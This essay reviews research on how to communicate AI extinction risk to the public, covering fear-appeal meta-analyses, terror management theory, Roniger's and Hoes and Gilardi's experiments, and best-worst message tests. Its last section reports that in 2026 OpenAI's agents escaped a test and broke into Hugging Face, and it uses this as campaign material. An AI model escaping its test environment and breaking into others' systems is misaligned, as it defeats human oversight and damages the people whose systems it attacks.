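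Witte's model is hard to test because nobody can measure a threat and a remedy on the same scale, so a defender of the model can always explain a frightening message's failure by saying that it passed the critical point. Witte also counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear. The neighbours might see their protests as a way of controlling the danger, and a campaigner who wants people to march against AI companies would probably agree.

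### Evidence from health campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none at all. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended, which is a modest effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

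Fear appeals worked about half as well when they didn't assure people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work. Messages without such an assurance had an average effect of 0.21, compared with 0.43 for messages with one. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Their meta-analysis therefore supports only a milder version of the common warning, repeated in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

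Requests for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, were also about twice as effective as requests for repeated actions, such as exercising. Very frightening messages seemed to work about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05 in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, but the margin of error was 0.29, so the extra fear could still help or hurt substantially.

The comparison between messages with and without remedies was not randomized. Different researchers wrote the messages about different dangers, so something else may explain part of the gap. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples, and more than half the samples consisted of university students. People may also agree with a message and then do nothing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles,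 found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference.

Some researchers still reject fear appeals altogether. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think such appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The meta-analysis is good evidence against that view for health messages. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of these experiments tested whether fear makes people act on a danger they already accept, such as lung cancer, whereas readers of a superintelligence forecast first have to decide whether to believe it.

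### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk itself. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

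Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people out of 300 compared with 27, too large a gap to put down to chance. The fearful article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's.

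However, readers judged the fearful article less credible, so it raised their risk ratings by less than it otherwise would have.

Roniger also asked about two policies. Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI, the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, was higher in all three groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the three groups didn't differ significantly, and with about 300 people in each she could easily have missed a gap of five points. The fearful article increased support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development. Support for the pause was more likely among people who felt more afraid and less likely among those who felt more hopeful.

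Someone who thinks researchers will solve the problem has less reason to want their work halted. But people don't support a regulator unless they think it will achieve something, and Roniger found that this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. That fits the second step of Witte's model. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

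The main problem with the experiment is that it used only one article for each tone. The hopeful article also described efforts to reduce the risk, which gave readers a good reason to choose a lower rating whatever its tone. Any other difference between the articles, such as a clearer example, could have affected the results too. Roniger recognised this and tried to isolate emotion by asking people how they felt after reading. But some people may have felt afraid because the article had already convinced them. Using several articles for each tone would have been a better solution.

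Roniger called the work "highly imperfect" and asked readers to interpret it with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had only a summer to do it. She thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she found it hard to choose the right statistical analysis. With so many comparisons, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, so the jump in the highest risk ratings is more reliable than the finer differences between the two policies.

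### Do reminders of death make people reject the message?

Philip Trippenbach and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction fails partly because people can't bear to be reminded of their own death. They think a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention at first but then triggers psychological defences that lead most people to dismiss it.

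They base this on *terror management theory*, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people relieve the anxiety of knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Some people write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates a patriotic or an unpatriotic essay, and those who wrote about death should favour the patriotic one more.

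People can prefer a patriotic essay without rejecting a warning about AI. But the theory also includes a more immediate defence, in which people argue against whatever has reminded them of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues' argument depends on this part of the theory being correct.

Even the standard result is now in doubt. A 2010 meta-analysis put its average effect at a large 0.82 standard deviations, but bigger and stricter tests have mostly failed to find it. Many Labs 4 tested 2,220 people in 21 laboratories and estimated an effect of 0.07, which could easily be zero. According to the Center for Open Science, the project also examined whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise, so some laboratories used a method developed with the original researchers. The effect didn't appear with or without that method.

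Treger and colleagues also reported several failures to replicate. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more, with 101 and 784 participants. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023) found no significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias among 895 Japanese adults.

*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a related claim that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect across 64 results was 0.34, but estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15 after corrections for signs of selective publication and flexible analysis. One psychologist who has argued against the theory for over three decades still does not accept that the original effect is an illusion, and says his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

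Researchers can at least make people think about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students at 22 laboratories write about either their own death or dental pain. Some of the students then filled in the gaps in words such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of a possible six death-related words, those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more than those who had written about dental pain. The effect was strongest immediately after the writing task, although many supporters of terror management theory had expected people to suppress such thoughts at first. Rife and colleagues suggest that making people think about death need not make them more defensive.

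The health experiments provide a more direct test, because 89 of the 248 samples received messages that mentioned death. The effect of these messages on the same day was still in the intended direction, at 0.16. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, came closest to backfiring. Their average effect was −0.11, compared with 0.48 for similar messages that didn't mention death. Terror management theory predicts this pattern, but the margins of error overlapped, and the averages came from only 18 and six samples. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that their data didn't support the theory, though so few samples can't rule it out.

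The results on AI fit poorly with the theory that talk of extinction makes people deny the danger. If it did, more of Roniger's fearful readers should have chosen the lowest rating, but far fewer did. Georgiadis's participants raised their estimates after reading or watching items about extinction. At the Harvard talk about the book whose title Trippenbach and colleagues criticize, only 6 of the 89 people lowered their estimate, and Kestin and Soares report that 96% agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. Roniger's experiment had a control group, but the Georgiadis and Harvard studies did not.

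None of this rules out the possibility that readers avoid frightening articles. People paid to finish a survey have a reason to keep reading, but someone who finds the same article at home can close it after the headline. A better test would offer people several headlines and record which articles they opened and how far they read.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples count against their explanation. They say news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot provoked an extraordinary public response, although that story is also a reminder of death. They explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, by saying that many people at the time remembered bombed cities. If they are right, people respond to deaths they can connect with their own lives. Warnings of extinction may therefore mobilize people poorly, as they did in the paper's message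 test, for reasons that have little to do with terror.

### Annoyance, fatigue and distress

*Reactance* is the resistance people feel when they think somebody is trying to push them into something. The lower credibility of Roniger's fearful article may be a mild sign of it. But people who feel reactance can still change their behaviour. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either pictorial or text-only warnings on the cigarette packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. 40% of those who got pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those who got only text. A later analysis found that the pictures also caused more reactance, which weakened people's intention to quit but didn't cancel the overall benefit.

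Fatigue is harder to study because it builds up over time. In 2018, Soela Kim and Jiyeon So found that overweight adults who were tired of hearing about obesity reacted to a new message with more irritation and less attention. The experiments on AI mostly measure the response to a single message. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, for example, 1,794 people each read one story about harm from AI, and every story raised concern. Such experiments don't show how people respond to their fiftieth warning, which is closer to the situation of anyone who followed the news in the summer of 2026.

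Fear can also increase one kind of response while reducing another. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven ways of communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share information online the most, but reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. Pictures of climate disasters, which made people feel less able to act, had a similar drawback.

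A frightening message can harm readers even when it persuades them. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of this distress came from alarming messages rather than from climate change itself. Far fewer Americans worried about AI in daily life in 2023, but a writer who frightens readers about extinction should expect some of them to lose sleep.

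### Adding a remedy

Here is a warning that offers the reader nothing to do:

*AI companies are trying to build machines far more capable than any person. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. If the worst happens, nobody will be spared.*

A writer could continue it like this:

*Governments can reduce this danger by making companies pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful systems, as aircraft makers already must. Tests can't guarantee safety, but they could catch some dangerous systems in time. You can phone your representative and ask them to support such a law. It takes about five minutes.*

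The comparison with aircraft gives readers a reason to think the remedy could work. Admitting that tests can't guarantee safety makes the passage less comforting but easier to believe. The writer also asks for one short action, the kind of request that did better in the health experiments. But a phone call doesn't protect the caller the way sunscreen protects skin, because it works only if many other people call too. The passage would be stronger if the writer could name a particular bill and say the vote was close.

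The 5% is the same in both versions because the existence of a remedy isn't evidence about what the researchers believed. Some readers may still lower their own estimate if they expect governments to require the tests, which may be why Roniger's hopeful article raised risk ratings least. A writer who thinks safety tests would be useless shouldn't recommend them just because readers like a remedy. A writer who believes only a worldwide ban would work can ask readers to phone in support of a treaty, and admit that a treaty would be much harder to get.

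## Does talk of extinction persuade less than talk of jobs and children?

Campaigners who fear extinction could try to win support by talking about jobs and children instead. Most adults know what it would mean to lose a job, and parents can worry about what a chatbot tells their child without knowing about superintelligence. Two recent studies seem to give opposite advice about this switch. In one, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more dangerous and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the other, extinction came last of six themes. Both results can be right, because the first team asked what AI could do and the second asked which messages would move people to act.

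### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The sociologist Alex Hanna, the linguist Emily Bender and *Nature*'s editors all made this claim in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

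Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all about one subject, which was extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that people would react to the subject and not to tabloid wording. This can't remove every difference in tone, since a headline about the end of humanity sounds alarming in any style.

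Participants then answered questions about how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who had read about extinction with people who had seen no headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so the table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

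| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
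| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The effect on readers' belief that AI is capable of causing catastrophe is the most solid result, because it appeared in two separate experiments. A rise of 0.25 equals one reader in four moving up a single step. On the ten-point scale, an equivalent rise would be about 0.56 points, but the measured difference was only 0.31, which could be chance.

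Belief that AI is capable of something also differs slightly from belief in a forecast, since someone can think AI capable of wiping out humanity and still doubt that it will. Participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a wording that blurred this distinction. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the flaw and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the main text of their article gives the effect on existential risk only for capability.

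The results for present harms are mixed. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of the distraction that critics predict. In the second, they thought the impact of present harms would be smaller, the only result that clearly supports the critics. The third and largest experiment didn't replicate it. The unadjusted p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 for that experiment, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

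Participants in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

But a participant can give both dangers a high rating, while a newspaper's front page, a research budget and a parliament's timetable all have limited room. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the experiments count against the idea that individuals become distracted, but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to count grants, hearings and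 laws.

### Choosing the best and the worst

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

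This method is *best-worst scaling*, also known as MaxDiff. Its advantage is that people can't call everything very important, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time. In the simplest way of scoring the answers, you subtract the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people compare the same four messages:

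| Message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 50 | −0.45 |

These scores always add up to zero, so unless all the messages tie, at least one must have a negative score, however persuasive they all are. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with no intention of phoning their representative. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ann's willingness would rise to 9 after the message about jobs, 8 after children, 7 after weapons and 6 after extinction. Ben's would rise to 3, 2 and 1 after the first three and stay at 0 after extinction. Both would choose jobs as best and extinction as worst, so nobody could tell from their answers that the message about extinction would have worked well on Ann and not at all on Ben.

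In the real test, jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Chance is unlikely to explain the order of the 18 messages, since each had about 3,500 views.

It is less clear that the order applies to the themes in general, because three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. A poorly chosen sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

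Participants were also predicting what would persuade them, which people may do badly. In Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment, some readers strongly disliked essays that persuaded people about as well as the others did. A campaign could find out more by sending different messages to similar groups and counting how many people in each group sign its petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, one works for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank. They say they want to mobilize the public. Jobs and relationships had already looked like promising themes in Seismic's own survey in June 2025. But the four write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to come last. They acknowledge that they tested few messages.

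A warning of extinction can therefore make people think the danger is greater and still be the message they least expect to act on. Other figures in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* fit this explanation. Around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, while in Seismic's five-country survey 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. These levels are similar, so the difference may lie in what people would do about their concern.

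### Are jobs and children more personal?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the order partly by the *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember information better when we relate it to ourselves. In a 1977 experiment, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker showed people adjectives and asked a question about each, such as whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described them. People later remembered more of the words they had compared with themselves. By analogy, a parent can imagine losing a child more easily than a machine taking over the world, which nobody has experienced.

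The analogy is loose, because the original finding is about memory, not persuasion. The results of the message test don't fit it very well either. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom must have retired. People without children ranked that theme second. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality or mental health, although far more Americans have been poor or depressed than have faced a nuclear attack. Since such weapons also remind people of death, terror management theory doesn't explain the ranking any better.

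People also seem to worry more about AI's effects on others than on themselves. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. In Travis M.'s *Study Report* on the survey, 43% were more concerned about society and only 2.4% about themselves.

A message can fail because it is personal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups in July and August 2026 were unimpressed by the claim that AI is making us dumber. Participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though there was widespread concern about what it might do to children's education.

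A simpler explanation is that people already believe in the dangers to jobs and children. They have seen companies replace workers with machines, and they have read about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A message about extinction has to convince people that the danger is real before it can move them to act. Timing may matter too. In 2023, Choi found that people saw more risk in AI when a text placed its effects in the near future instead of the distant future.

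If this explanation is right, extinction should rank higher if people come to find the danger more believable.

### "It's not nuclear war bad"

Some people have explained in their own words why they reject a warning of extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI researchers and company heads. The signatories wanted the world to treat possible extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of Americans surveyed soon afterwards, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

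For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers put the statement to 1,101 new participants and asked them to explain their answers. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, sometimes under more than one heading:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
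| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people in the top row objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Agreeing with the statement means accepting both that AI might cause extinction and that it belongs on a list with nuclear war. Somebody who thinks AI is fairly dangerous could accept the first claim but not the second, and a pollster would record them as disagreeing with the whole statement.

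Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but also points out that people may reject the comparison without becoming less worried about AI. The comparison also makes clear that the signatories mean mass death, not lost jobs. Nobody in this study saw the statement without the comparison, so the results can't show whether the signatories would have done better to leave it out.

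Climate change wasn't in the statement, and people often raised it as a more urgent problem. Among younger people, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people. Some readers of the results thought the signatories should have included climate change. Others expected that adding it would annoy conservatives without satisfying anyone who thinks AI takes attention from the climate. This disagreement would also be easy to test.

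Only about ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, surprisingly few given how often critics raise it. The true number may be higher, since some of those who said only that AI won't cause extinction may have had *Terminator* in mind, and people don't always know why they believe what they do. Still, writers who open by insisting that they aren't talking about science fiction may be answering a less common objection than "not yet".

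The people who said "not yet" often concluded that nobody needs to worry now. One couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noticed that, 39 years later, it hadn't. A writer could answer that some precautions take years to prepare, without claiming that superintelligence is close.

### Does a fuller explanation help?

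If people reject the forecast because they haven't heard the reasons for it, a longer explanation should make it more convincing. Clearer Thinking tested this with sixteen possible problems with AI, including superintelligence. It gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 people the same definitions plus longer descriptions with examples. The longer description of superintelligence described a scenario in which a billion machines, each smarter than any human, work together, and it ended with the possible death of all life on Earth.

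Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.14 higher among people who read the longer descriptions. That difference was not statistically significant, and Travis M. concluded that the extra detail made no difference. This is too strong. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.85, which is a guess, the margin of error was

1.96 × 0.85 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.17,

so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3. The extinction headlines had an effect of 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale with the same number of steps, and the test could have missed an effect of that size. The 0.14 is also an average over all sixteen problems, so it doesn't show what the longer text did for superintelligence.

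The ranking of the sixteen problems is more informative. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control took the top three places, jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. People were still, on average, more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence, so here too a low rank doesn't mean that people dismiss the danger. Relationships with AI companions came fifteenth, although 60% of people in Seismic's survey were concerned about AI's effect on relationships. Clearer Thinking didn't ask specifically about children, who may be the main reason the theme does well elsewhere.

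Longer texts have changed opinions in other experiments. In May 2024, researchers gave some of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and the others only a definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The researchers concluded in the journal Science Communication in 2025 that framing has a powerful influence on beliefs about AI and on support for developing it. This is evidence that the choice between risks and benefits matters, but the articles dealt with fairly ordinary harms, so it doesn't show that talk of jobs persuades better than talk of extinction.

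The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that stories work best when they show the danger through a human character. Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions mostly explained how a problem might arise, and few followed a particular person. The description of superintelligence had no human character.

Wilson also got a large response from a three-minute article that explained superintelligence directly. It used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to choose adults to run it. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This was a small pilot study of one article, so it shows at most that some people will listen to the argument when somebody explains it simply.

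### Leading with jobs or saying "extinction"

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms that people already recognise. Their argument goes like this:

1. Politicians seldom resist a powerful industry over an issue that voters rarely think about.
2. Jobs and children can get voters to think about AI, and extinction has so far failed to.
3. Laws against nearer harms can require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for damage.
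4. Governments can later use the same laws and inspectors against catastrophic risks.

They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as a single cause, "the environment".

The third step is the weakest, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly admit. A government that wants to protect children from chatbots could impose an age limit and stop there. A government worried about jobs could pay for retraining. Neither measure would do much about a superintelligence that a company trains for its own researchers and never releases. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that campaigners must deliberately link each nearer-term harm to broader rules, but politicians may not follow.

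The best approach therefore depends on the policy a campaigner wants. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included federal safety tests, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and an emergency "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction, but one who wants companies to stop building superintelligence does, because worries about jobs or homework wouldn't justify such a drastic step. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article raised support for a pause more than the hopeful one did.

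Honesty is a separate reason to say "extinction". Suppose a campaigner wants to prevent extinction, but her leaflet mentions only chatbots and children. If the government responds with an age limit, her supporters will think they have won, even though she will think they have achieved almost nothing. They may feel used when they find out what her aim was. Critics who already suspect that warnings about AI have a hidden motive would be right in this case.

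That objection doesn't apply to every campaign that begins with jobs. Someone who cares about both unemployment and extinction can honestly start with either. Trippenbach and colleagues have also published their strategy, so they are hardly hiding it, although most people who see a leaflet won't read the paper behind it. A writer can avoid the problem by putting both concerns in the same text:

*AI companies can't yet reliably predict how a chatbot will treat a child in distress. Some researchers fear that the same companies will be unable to control machines far more capable than people, and that this could end in human extinction. Independent tests before release would protect children and might catch some dangerous machines, but they may not be enough to prevent the worst.*

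Here the nearer harm attracts attention and also gives people a reason to doubt that companies understand their own products, which makes the forecast a little more plausible. Job losses wouldn't raise that doubt, since a machine that takes someone's job may be working as its makers intended.

The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied suggests that people who choose to attend will listen to a direct warning. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned ordinary voters to a campaign that starts with either jobs or extinction, then followed them long enough to see who took part.

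### After the break-ins of 2026

Most of this research predates the summer of 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident bears on two objections people had raised in 2023. People who had said "not yet" could now see AI systems doing serious damage without being told to, and the incident was a clear counterexample to the belief that AI would do only what its programmers told it. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a company is very far from overpowering humanity.

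Engagious happened to be testing messages at the time, in focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. In these "dial tests", participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced these citations with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

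Engagious gives no figures, however, and focus groups aren't a representative sample. It also changed other parts of the script. For the August version, for example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. These changes may have contributed to the effect.

Participants in August mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and several other films, but the comparison doesn't seem to have made them dismiss the danger. This somewhat supports skluug's advice to admit the resemblance to fiction, though the advice may work only when the speaker can also point to a real event.

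The August script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the break-in, and finally raised the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity. Engagious recommends this order for both liberals and conservatives. But Engagious didn't test the reverse order, so its results are better evidence for including a real incident than for starting with jobs.

The polling is less dramatic. The share of respondents who named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction rose ten points between December 2025 and the end of the summer, but the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed. In Gallup's surveys, the number of people naming technology as the country's most important problem has risen since July, but only from fewer than six in a sample of 1,200 to about twelve, which could easily be chance.

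The September polls by Quinnipiac and POLITICO found high levels of concern about human survival, but there are no published spring polls with the same wording to compare them with. Even if there were, the September polls couldn't separate the effects of the Hugging Face attack, the Anthropic researcher's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, which all happened within about two months.

The unprompted answers are the best sign that more people now think of loss of control, but they don't show that people would act on a warning about it. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, and wrote that the risks of an AI takeover were "unprecedented and quite abstract". None of the three messages that came last could mention the attack, but a campaigner in the autumn of 2026 can describe it as an actual loss of control.
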